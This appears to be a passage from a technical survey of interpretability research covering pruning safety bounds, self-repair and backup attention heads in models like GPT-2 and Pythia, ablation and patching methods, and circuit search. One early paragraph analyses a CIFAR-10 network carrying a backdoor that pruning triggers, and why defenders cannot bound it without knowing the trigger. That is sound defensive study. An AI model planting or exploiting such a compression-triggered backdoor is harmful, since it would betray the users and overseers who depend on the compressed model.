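Any change smaller than γ / (√2 · L) is safe for a given input. The network can therefore be compressed more when its prediction is confident, but less if the network is sensitive.

Suppose the last layer receives the activations (3, 4) and the right class leads by 2. The smallest change to the layer that produces a tie is to subtract (0.12, 0.16) from the right class's weights and add the same amounts to the competing class's weights. The right class's score then falls by 0.12 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 = 1 and the competing class's score rises by 1. The four changes have a total size of √0.08, or about 0.28. The formula gives the same number, because L for this layer is the length of (3, 4), which is 5, and 2 / (√2 × 5) is about 0.28.

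For an earlier layer, Evans and Tanner work backward from the desired scores to the output the layer would have to produce, then calculate the smallest change in its weights that produces it. This requires the later layers to be reversible, at least near the current values. In the five-layer network they tested, the calculated minimum ranged from 0.10 to 0.42 depending on the layer. They then trained one layer at a time to change the network's answer while keeping the change in the weights small. Every successful change was larger than the calculated minimum, and the closest was about 6% larger.

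The general bound also applies to a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor that pruning activates. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and the estimated sensitivity was about 564, so a change to the weights smaller than about 0.0032 could not alter the class. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by 0.0020 in total, which was within the safe range, because the deleted weights were tiny. The class changed at 17% sparsity, when the change had reached 0.0914, nearly 30 times the threshold. Crossing the threshold therefore makes a change of class possible but not certain. Across the test images, the backdoor needed about 20% sparsity to succeed more than 70% of the time.

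The guarantee is narrow. Evans and Tanner estimate L from the network's sensitivity at its original weights, but the network could be more sensitive somewhere between those weights and the pruned ones. A strict proof would need an upper limit on sensitivity that holds over that whole range. The threshold also applies to only one input, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can calculate safe thresholds for ordinary images but not for the triggered images on which the backdoor would appear. And people who prune language models often remove half of the weights, far more than the 10% that was safe for this image.

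The calculation is still useful for deciding where to compress. In Phi-2, Evans and Tanner estimated that low-rank approximation could reduce the rank from the full 2,560 to about 1,900, or about 2,100 under a more cautious bound, without changing the answers on their test samples. The lower figure assumes that the network responds linearly to small changes, so they treat it as a measure of sensitivity, not a guarantee. Later layers were more sensitive than earlier ones, so a user who wants to preserve the model's behavior could compress the early layers more heavily, and should check the late ones first if the behavior changes.

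## Backup heads and self-repair in language models, 2022 to 2024

The backup network of units A and B is an invented example, but GPT-2 Small has attention heads that behave somewhat like B. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to identify every head that the model uses for one narrow task, and they came across these backup heads while checking that their list was complete.

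### How GPT-2 Small picks the right name

The task is to continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. One way to solve it is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. GPT-2 Small gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. The margin averages 3.56, and a margin of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

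Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers three heads called name-movers away from "John". The name-movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the score of whichever name they attend to. Two more heads, the negative name-movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Wang and colleagues guess that these help the model hedge, because training penalizes confident wrong answers heavily.

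The three name-movers have larger positive direct effects on the margin than any other heads in the model. When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names, the margin fell by only 5%.

When Wang and colleagues measured the direct effects again, other heads had changed. The negative name-movers lowered the margin for "Mary" less than before, and one of them now raised it slightly. Several heads that had contributed little before the removal were now the main source of the margin. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name-movers. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name-movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two follow other patterns.

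*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of the study with new software and found the same three name-movers and two negative heads. Replacing the name-movers' outputs with their averages improved the margin slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. An experimenter who relied on removal alone would conclude that these three heads play no part in the answer, when they contribute the most to it.

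Backups also make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues removed every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its margin, which suggests that little is missing, but a circuit could pass that test without containing any backups. They therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike for most choices of heads, but a deliberate search found sets whose removal left their margins as much as 3.09 apart.

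### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation for removed layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They removed one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gives on a different statement. Because the result depends on which statement they used for the replacement, they averaged over 15 of them.

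"The Hydra Effect" calculates each layer's direct effect by multiplying its output by the model's final matrix, and measures its total effect by removing the layer and running the rest of the model. If later layers don't compensate for the removal, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because the layer's own contribution is lost and later layers that relied on its output may also work less well.

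A layer's direct effect was usually larger than its total effect and, except in the last layers, predicted it poorly. Compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where later layers restored about 70% of what the removal had taken away. Removing a layer there that directly contributed 1 logit would therefore reduce the logit by only about 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues identified two sources of this compensation. In their example, removing the heads of layer 18 made the heads of layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads. The second source was the late MLP layers, many of which push down the leading token in the intact model. When an attention layer that promotes the token is removed, these MLPs push it down less.

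When the removed layer was early in the network, most of the compensation came from attention layers. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from the MLPs, and the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the compensation. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored. Most of the recovery at that depth comes from layers doing less of something they were already doing, so the image of heads growing back fits poorly there.

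Wang and colleagues had suggested that the behavior they saw in GPT-2 Small was caused by dropout, which favors networks with backups. But the Chinchilla model compensates too, and it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for compensation, though it may strengthen compensation in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training itself occasionally breaks a component and so favors networks that keep working without it.

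### Copy suppression

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, one of the two negative name-movers, also suppresses words that aren't names. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) give the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers tend to predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love". The head attends to the earlier occurrence of the predicted word and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war". In a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the head similarly stops the model from predicting a third "Adobe".

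McDougall and colleagues first examined the head's weights. For about 85% of vocabulary tokens, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. They then replaced the head with a stripped-down version that could only lower the scores of tokens it attended to, and only if the model was already predicting them strongly. On ordinary web text, this version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The figure falls to 45% if one measures how much the head changes the error on each token, whether up or down.

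This mechanism produces apparent repair even though no other unit takes over the lost work. For example, the name-movers might raise the margin by 3 while the copy suppression head, responding to the prediction of "Mary", lowers it by 1. Removing the name-movers weakens that prediction, so the head has less to suppress. In the extreme case, both effects vanish and the margin falls by 2 instead of 3.

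McDougall and colleagues measured self-repair in GPT-2 Small by removing the name-movers and adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. When the researchers replaced only the name-movers' input to these two heads, the heads went from favoring "Mary" to attending about equally to both names, which is strong evidence that they respond to the name-movers.

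The backup heads respond in the opposite way. An analysis of the weights suggests that the name-movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to a name that the name-movers have already copied. Without that output, the backup heads attend more to the name, which raises its score and helps restore the margin.

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | lowers its score | raises its score |
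| Attention to "Mary" while the name-movers work | more | less |
| Change when the name-movers are gone | suppress less | copy more |

It isn't clear what signal the backup heads respond to. The obvious candidate is the part of the name-movers' output that raises the score of "Mary", but deleting only that part from the input of the backup heads changed most of them very little.

### One head at a time, on ordinary text

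These studies used narrow sets of prompts or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and tested them on the kind of text the models had learned from. They studied models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using up to a million tokens of text, and replaced each head's output with its output on an unrelated passage. They defined self-repair as

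self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose that a head contributes 0.5 directly, so that removing it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair on average. The repair was usually partial, so removing the head still lowered the logit somewhat. Its size varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it was far smaller than the head's direct effect, and sometimes it was larger, in which case the model did better without a head that had been helping. For some heads with sizable direct effects, the direct effect on a token had no clear relationship to the result of removing the head.

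Averaging over tokens can misrepresent how much a model compensates for the removal of a head. If a head contributes 1 logit to each of two tokens, and removing it lowers one logit by 1.2 and raises the other by 0.2, the average fall is 0.5. The model appears to have made up for half of the lost contribution, although the first logit fell by more than the head had contributed and the second rose above its original value.

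Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is tolerable when the goal is only to find which units belong in a circuit. A few units usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if their measured effects shrink by half. The risk of missing a unit is greater for borderline units, and on narrow tasks like the one with Mary and John, where repair can be almost complete.

### Repair by rescaling

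Some of the heads that appeared to be repaired were in the last layer. In the Pythia models, a layer's heads and MLP run in parallel, so no later head or neuron can respond when a last-layer head is removed. The only remaining step that could produce the apparent repair is layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the final scores by dividing it by a number proportional to its length.

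Suppose the residual stream is (8, 6) and the correct token's logit is 10 times the first entry divided by the stream's length. The length is √(64 + 36) = 10, so the logit is 8. One head contributed (3.5, 0), so its direct effect is 10 × 3.5 / 10 = 3.5. Without the head, we would expect a logit of 8 − 3.5 = 4.5.

But the stream is now (4.5, 6) and its length is only 7.5, so the logit is 10 × 4.5 / 7.5 = 6. It has fallen by 2 instead of 3.5, which gives a measured self-repair of 1.5. This comes from dividing what remains of the stream by a smaller length, since there is no later unit to compensate.

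In general, if S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, a head with no later units to influence changes the logit by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

In the example, S/S′ is 4/3, and the formula gives 8/3 − 14/3 = −2. The first term is the increase in the existing logit, and the second is the enlarged loss from removing the head. The first term can exceed the increase in that loss because the whole logit is usually larger than one head's share of it.

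Rescaling can more than make up for the loss of a head. If the head had contributed (2, 3.5) instead, its direct effect on the logit would be +2. Removing it would leave (6, 2.5), which has a length of 6.5, so the logit would rise from 8 to about 9.2. Rushing and Nanda observed similar increases after removing a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, particularly when they replaced its output with zeros.

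For one head in the same model, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest, the divisor shrank 91% of the time when the head's output was replaced with its output from other text, 99% with its average output and 100% with zeros. A likely reason is that on these tokens, the head and much of the rest of the model point toward the same answer, so removing the head shortens the stream. Even a small change in the divisor matters because the logits are large. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a 10-logit lead over another token grows by about 0.2.

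Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They present this as a rough indication. The repair on individual tokens was sometimes many times larger than the direct effect, so they used only the top 2% of tokens and capped each percentage between 0 and 100. An average of 30% could then mean that rescaling restores 30% of the effect on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. They also sometimes describe the figure as a share of the repair, which would be a different quantity.

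An experimenter can avoid the problem by holding the divisor at its original value during the removal or, more drastically, by using a model without the rescaling step. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used some further training to remove layer normalization from every GPT-2 model, with a small loss of accuracy. Direct effects calculated for these models are exact, and this kind of apparent repair can't occur in them.

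### Neurons that erase

Rescaling leaves most of the repair unexplained. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the rest to individual MLP neurons that normally erase some of what an earlier unit adds to a logit. When that unit is removed, these neurons erase less, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same behavior in whole MLP layers.

A few neurons often account for a large part of self-repair. Each MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet after one late head was removed, the neuron in the last layer that compensated most made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensate most differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

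Self-repair appears concentrated in a few neurons partly because of a focus on the largest changes. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer shift a little after a removal, some up and some down, and many of these shifts cancel. The contributions of the most helpful neurons can therefore add up to more than the total repair, because many small losses elsewhere offset the excess.

Erasure is also common in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The reversal grows and shrinks with the earlier layer's contribution, so damaging one layer should automatically reduce the correction that follows. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between adjacent layers, so the pattern can't explain the original findings about the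 name-movers.

### Why a model would repair itself

Language models keep all their heads in normal use, so it would be odd for training to produce repair for its own sake. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models had learned to compensate for damage, but the rescaling result made them more cautious. Rescaling serves other purposes and produces repair only because removing a head shortens the residual stream vector. Other cases of repair may also be side effects of putting a model into a state that no real input would produce.

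Rushing and Nanda (2024) tentatively favor an explanation of self-repair called iterative inference, in which each layer treats the residual stream as a draft of the answer and reduces whatever error remains. Several heads may be able to copy a name, and once one has done so, the others no longer need to. If that head is removed, the error remains and a later head can correct it. Backup heads would then be ordinary heads that usually run too late to be useful.

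Some evidence supports iterative inference. The backup name-movers copy names in other kinds of text, and they also do so on the Mary and John sentences when given the residual stream from before the name-movers ran. In GPT-2 Medium, adding a certain head's output to its own input makes the head contribute less, as if the work were already done. However, heads that find the previous token or continue a repeated sequence don't seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these tasks may be too basic or too complex for several layers to share, so iterative inference probably describes only some heads.

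### Less repair in larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models, and more recent work suggests that larger ones recover less. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) returned to the Mary and John task and split the repair into copy suppression heads that suppress less, changes in all other heads and MLPs, and rescaling. When they removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name, the model recovered 0.97 logits of the loss. Copy suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this and the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, leaving about 0.14, or 14% of the repair, for rescaling.

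They then compared Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order. In each model, they removed enough of the copying heads to take away roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They also repeated the removal while holding the most responsive backup heads, or both these and the copy suppression heads, at their original outputs. Four of the six models show the pattern:

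| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | With backups held | With both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The two smallest models did slightly better after the damage because their repair more than made up for the lost contribution. This repair came mostly from the copy suppression heads, since the margin fell substantially only when these heads were also kept from changing. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the margin fell by about two thirds of the removed contribution. Its copy suppression heads reduced the margin by only about 5% in the intact model, compared with 25% in the smallest model, so easing their suppression could restore little of the loss.

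Backup heads still helped in the largest model, where holding them fixed made the loss about 0.3 logits worse. But the combined direct effect of all the remaining heads rose by only 0.07. The helpful changes were spread over 34 heads in this model, but concentrated in one head in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that harmful changes partly cancel the helpful ones.

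The comparison covers one task with templated sentences, and a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters recovered most of a loss on another task. The trend still matters for anyone who compresses models, because a method that looks harmless on a small model may rely on repair that doesn't happen in a larger one. When Gupta and colleagues stored the copying heads' weights at 4-bit precision instead of removing the heads, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest.

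## What an ablation measures, 2022 to 2026

To remove a head from a language model, the experimenter has to replace its output with some other value, because later layers still read the residual stream. The self-repair experiments used averages, outputs from other text, or zeros. A replacement that contains no information about the current input can still impair the model, and this effect is easy to mistake for the importance of the removed unit.

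### Five values to put in a unit's place

In a simple example, a network's output equals the activation of one unit, which is 2 on seven out of ten inputs and 12 on the other three. The table shows the average error for five kinds of ablation.

| Ablation | Value inserted | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 46 | 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 21 | 4.2 |
| Resample | 2 or 12, from a random input | 42 | 4.2 |
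| Peak | 2, the most common value | 30 | 3 |
| Optimal | the constant with the lowest error | 21 (inserting 5) | 3 (inserting 2) |

All five ablations delete the same information, because none of the inserted values depends on the current input. But measured by squared error, the unit looks more than twice as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation.

Zero ablation measures what happens when a unit contributes nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The difference is large for a head that always adds 100 to some entry of the stream. The head carries no information about the input, but zeroing it could ruin the output because training fitted the later weights to a stream that includes the 100. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence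 Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a similar case in a small model that continues number sequences. Replacing the outputs of the first layer's heads with their averages raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so these heads seem to add something close to a constant.

Zero may also be a value that the unit never takes, as in the example. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that an unusual zero can act as a strong signal to the units that receive it. The average is arguably a better substitute for missing information, since it is the natural guess for someone who doesn't know the unit's value.

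Mean ablation measures how much the network relies on the unit's variation over a set of inputs, so the result depends on which inputs are chosen. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that averaging preserves whatever stays constant across the set. If every input is a sentence in which one person gives something to another, the average can still carry the information that the next word should be a name. This is useful for studying how a model chooses between two names, but it would hide the effect of a head that signals that a name is due. The average can also be a value that the unit never takes. The example unit is never at 5, and a later unit could respond to 5 differently than to 2 or 12.

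Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input, and measures the effect of getting that unit's information from the wrong input. The inserted value is one the unit takes on a real input, but it may conflict with activations in the rest of the network. If a name-mover head's output comes from a sentence about Alice, for example, the model loses the head's support for "Mary" and gains support for "Alice", a name that isn't in the original sentence.

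Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. To find that value, they sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and take the middle of the fullest bin. They reason that a neuron has a resting value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, so peak ablation is meant to show what the network would do if the neuron stayed at rest. Most of the neurons they studied had activations centered on zero, so zero, mean and peak ablation would insert nearly the same value. But some had two peaks, neither at zero. The most common value of such a neuron may itself carry information, and inserting it on the wrong input would cause the same kind of conflict as resampling.

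Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, search for the constant that does the least damage. If f(x) is the intact network's output, f(x; u = a) is its output with unit u held at a, and L measures the difference between the two, the optimal constant is

a\* = the value of a that minimizes E_x [ L(f(x; u = a), f(x)) ],

where E_x is the average over the task's inputs. There is no general formula for a\*, so they start from the unit's mean and improve it by gradient descent. Optimal ablation asks how well the rest of the network could do without any information from the unit.

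Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information about the current input, and spoofing, which comes from misleading or inconsistent information in the replacement. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the best constant. A random replacement amounts to picking a constant at random, so its average loss is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Any loss beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore be spoofing. Some of the loss from optimal ablation may also be spoofing, because even the best constant may mislead later units a little. The best constant also depends on the measure of error, which is why the example has two optimal values.

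### How much the choice matters

Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small one at a time on the task with Mary and John. As a reference, they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names. Because the two sentences are so similar, the replacement avoids most conflicts but can retain some information about the original sentence. The method also requires matched sentences, which are hard to write for many tasks.

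| Ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median unit) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median unit, at least 89% of the loss from zero ablation came from spoofing. The ablation method also affects which units look important. Zero ablation ranked them quite differently from counterfactual ablation, while optimal ablation gave a ranking similar to the counterfactual one without needing matched sentences.

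Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen neurons inside attention heads, meaning single entries of a head's output before its last matrix. They tested OPT and Mistral, which predict the next token, RoBERTa, which fills in missing tokens, and ViT, which classifies images. With half of these neurons ablated, the models gave the right answer this often (in percent):

| | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa | ViT |
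|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample (best version) | 29.9 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did slightly less damage in the three text models. In ViT, the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation were smaller than the variation between random choices of neurons. With 90% of the neurons ablated, RoBERTa's accuracy was 6.4% under peak ablation and 11.2% under zero ablation. Resampling probably did so badly because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens, generated text and random pixels. Li and Janson drew theirs from other sentences of the same task, which disrupts the model much less.

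The choice of replacement value can matter even more when an experimenter keeps a few units and replaces everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) identified the units that contribute most to each prediction in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. Replacing these units with zeros changed the prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for averages and 75% for resampled values. Keeping only these units and replacing the rest with zeros preserved the prediction in 33% of cases, compared with 5% for averages and 3% for resampled values.

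Zeros do better here because setting everything except the chosen units to zero removes contributions that lower the predicted token's score. The advantage therefore has little to do with the chosen units. In this model, the contributions that lower the score are about twenty times as large in total as the net contribution, so without them the score can end up higher than in the intact model, as happened with the cancelling pair.

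Optimal constants also make small circuits look better. With 1,000 connections kept in GPT-2 Small, the best circuit Li and Janson found under optimal ablation had a loss 88% lower than the best one under resampling, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the model's behavior than earlier measurements suggested. This is plausible, but they trained the constants while selecting the circuit, so some of the improvement could come from constants that raise the performance of an incomplete circuit, much as a trained mask can create a function instead of finding one.

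Other conclusions hardly depend on the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy lost under zero ablation and under mean ablation for circuits of heads and MLP layers in five language models. For circuits of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how the researchers selected the neurons. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), mean ablation did less damage than zero ablation in GPT-2 Small but led to the same classification of the study's two main groups of units. Comparisons between large sets of units are therefore fairly safe, but the size of a single unit's effect means little unless the replacement value is known.

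### States the network never reaches

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations away from those that real inputs produce. Whether this distorts the result depends on the later layers. Suppose two units are always both 0 or both 1 on real inputs. Setting the first to 0 while the second stays at 1 creates a combination that no real input produces. This is harmless if the next layer adds the two. But if a later unit computes max(0, second − first), it outputs 0 on every real input and 1 under this ablation.

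Unit B in the backup network computes max(0, x − A). Its response to the loss of A could be a learned safeguard or an accident in a state the network never encountered in training. Ablating A can't show which, because B would behave the same way in both cases.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a benchmark for methods that detect misleading interventions. The benchmark uses real models with added pathways that have no effect on the output for its ordinary prompts. If an intervention changes the output through one of these pathways, the experimenter knows that the result doesn't reflect the model's normal computation and can check whether a detection method flags it.

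### Patching moves a difference, ablation removes a level

In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a unit's activation with its activation from another, chosen input. Khemais shows that patching and ablation measure different quantities, even in a network so simple that no unit affects another, though researchers often treat them as two tests of the same thing.

In this idealized network, the decision depends on the sign of a sum,

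s(x) = b + Σᵢ cᵢ(x),

where cᵢ(x) is the contribution of unit i on input x and b is a constant. Consider an input A, for which the right answer requires a positive sum, and an input B, for which it requires a negative one. Patching unit i from A into B changes the sum on B by cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B), the difference between the unit's contributions. Setting the unit to zero changes it by −cᵢ(B), which depends only on the unit's level on B.

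The size of a unit's effect when patched does not limit the size of its effect when ablated, or vice versa. For example, a unit that contributes 5 on both inputs, A and B, has no effect when patched and an effect of −5 when ablated. A unit that contributes 2 on A and nothing on B has an effect of 2 when patched and none when ablated.

Now suppose two units each contribute 2.5 on A and 0.5 on B, and the constant is −2. The sums are −2 + 5 = 3 on A and −2 + 1 = −1 on B, so both decisions are right.

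| Change | Sum on A | Sum on B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | −1 |
| one unit patched from A into B | 3 | 1 |
| one unit set to zero | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| both units set to zero | −2 | −2 |

Patching either unit into B flips the decision, so each unit seems able to control the answer by itself. But setting either one to zero flips neither decision, so each also seems dispensable. After one unit is set to zero, the other contributes exactly what it did before, though an experimenter who ran both tests might conclude that it takes over.

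Khemais points out that this resembles the evidence for self-repair, including the Hydra effect, though no repair takes place. The two look alike only if the experimenter looks at the decision. Removing a unit lowers the sum on A by 2.5, the unit's whole direct effect, so measuring the sum would show no repair. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda measured logits, so the example can't explain their results, but it is a good reason to distrust claims of repair based only on whether the answer changed.

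In a purely additive network, patching and ablation differ only in the value r that replaces a unit's contribution, but in this example that difference is enough to change the answer. The replacement changes the sum on B by r − cᵢ(B). The sum is −1.5 when r is 0, 0 when r is the unit's average over the two inputs (1.5), and 1 when r is the value from A (2.5). A sum of 0 is exactly on the boundary between the answers.

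Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small trained transformer. Patching the output of its first MLP layer flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but the network still answered 57% of the questions correctly when Khemais edited the weights to ablate the same output.

### When two inputs collapse onto one answer

Setting both units in the table to zero gives a sum of −2 for both inputs, so the network gives both the answer that is right only for B. Khemais calls this conditional collapse because the network has lost a rule that made its answer depend on the kind of input.

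According to the theory, both sums move to the midpoint of the original two, here (3 − 1)/2 = 1, if and only if nothing left in the network distinguishes the inputs and the removed contributions average zero over the pair. The sign of the midpoint then determines the network's answer to both inputs, and exactly one of the two answers is wrong.

The units in the table meet the condition that nothing else distinguishes the inputs, since removing them leaves only the constant. But together they contributed 5 on A and 1 on B, an average of 3, so both sums land 3 below the midpoint, at −2, and both inputs get the answer that is right for B. In a second network, two units each contribute 1 on A and −1 on B, and the constant is 1. The intact sums are again 3 and −1, but the contributions average zero. Removing both units leaves a sum of 1 on each input, so both inputs get the answer that is right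 for A.

In a real network, neither condition holds exactly. Let d be the average of the removed contributions and g the difference that remains between the two sums. After the removal, the sums are

midpoint − d + g/2 on A, and midpoint − d − g/2 on B.

Therefore, if the midpoint is farther from zero than |d| + |g|/2, both sums must have the same sign as the midpoint. Real measurements can meet this criterion.

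### Tests on trained networks

To test the theory, Khemais trained five small transformers on a task with two kinds of question. Each sequence lists three keys with their values, followed by a marker and one more token. The marker indicates whether that token is a plain key or a key disguised by a fixed code. The network must give the key's value, decoding the key first if it is disguised. A collapse produces recognizable errors, because the network either decodes plain keys or looks up disguised keys without decoding them.

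Khemais used patching to find the heads and MLP layers that distinguish the two kinds of question, then edited their weights to remove the few output directions that carried the distinction. In one network, editing a single head caused the decoding error on 93% of plain questions, while the network still got 96% of the disguised ones right. When Khemais also edited the same layer's MLP, the network instead took the key at face value on 98% of disguised questions and got nearly all the plain ones right.

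In the idealized network, two removals that both meet the conditions can't collapse the same pair in opposite directions. The larger removal clearly failed the condition that the removed contributions average zero. Their average was 6.3 in size, compared with 4.2 for the midpoint, so the removal could push both sums past zero, as in the example that ended at −2.

Khemais tested the practical criterion on 39 combinations of heads and MLP layers, with 120 pairs of inputs for each. The criterion guaranteed a collapse in 10.0% of these cases, although both sums ended up on the midpoint's side in 44.5%. The midpoint is usually close to zero because it averages a positive and a negative number, so even moderate values of d and g exceed it. Still, combinations that met the criterion more often tended to collapse more often, with a rank correlation of 0.66. The criterion is more useful for ranking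 removals than for predicting what a particular one will do.

Khemais also tested the assumption that removing one unit leaves the others unchanged, which is false in a transformer. For each combination, Khemais calculated what the sum would be if the surviving contributions stayed fixed, and compared it with the sum in the edited network. The interaction is the largest gap between the two over the test inputs. Across the 39 combinations, the theory tended to predict the edited network's answer on a smaller share of inputs when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

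Some of that correlation is built in, because a predicted sum with a large error is also likely to have the wrong sign. Measuring the interaction also requires running the edited network, which already gives the experimenter the result being predicted.

A cutoff would have been more useful than the correlation. In the first 14 combinations, the theory succeeded whenever the interaction was below about 6.8 logits and failed whenever it was above about 10, with none in between. Khemais then fixed this rule and applied it to all 39 combinations with new inputs. Nine did not fit the rule, and seven fell inside the previously empty gap. Three of the original 14 changed sides because of the new inputs alone. The correlation held up better, at −0.85 in the 25 new combinations and −0.90 in 15 combinations from a smaller network trained on a different task.

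Evidence from a real language model is more limited. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, where swapping who gives the object changes the right name. For each pair, a patching search selected six heads or MLP layers. Setting all six to zero shrank the difference between the two sums to between 17% and 40% of its original size in four pairs, but only to 76% in the fifth. Patching had almost completely switched the answer in that pair, so units that are enough to change an answer need not be the only ones that support it.

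In three of the pairs, Khemais also removed one head and one MLP layer together. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7 to 33% of their combined size. The head and the MLP were always in different layers. The theory has an exact formula for this case but no useful limit on the size of the interaction. In the small transformers, interactions across layers were often as large as those within a layer, and the two often partly cancelled. Adding up single-unit effects is therefore unreliable even when the units are far apart in the network.

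## Searching a finished network for the units behind one behaviour, 2021 to 2026

To remove one behaviour from a trained network and leave everything else alone, someone has to choose which units to remove. Testing units one at a time is a poor way to do this, because backup units look dispensable when tested alone, and the effects of removing single units often don't add up to the effect of removing them together. The alternative is to search for a whole mask at once and judge it by how the masked network behaves.

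### Masks read off a decision tree

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, get their masks from a second, simpler model. They fit a decision tree to predict an image's class from the activations of one late layer of an image network. At each branching point, the tree computes a weighted sum of the activations and sends the image right if the sum is zero or more, and left if it is negative. Each path ends at a class. The fitting procedure penalizes nonzero weights, so each branching point uses only some of the neurons.

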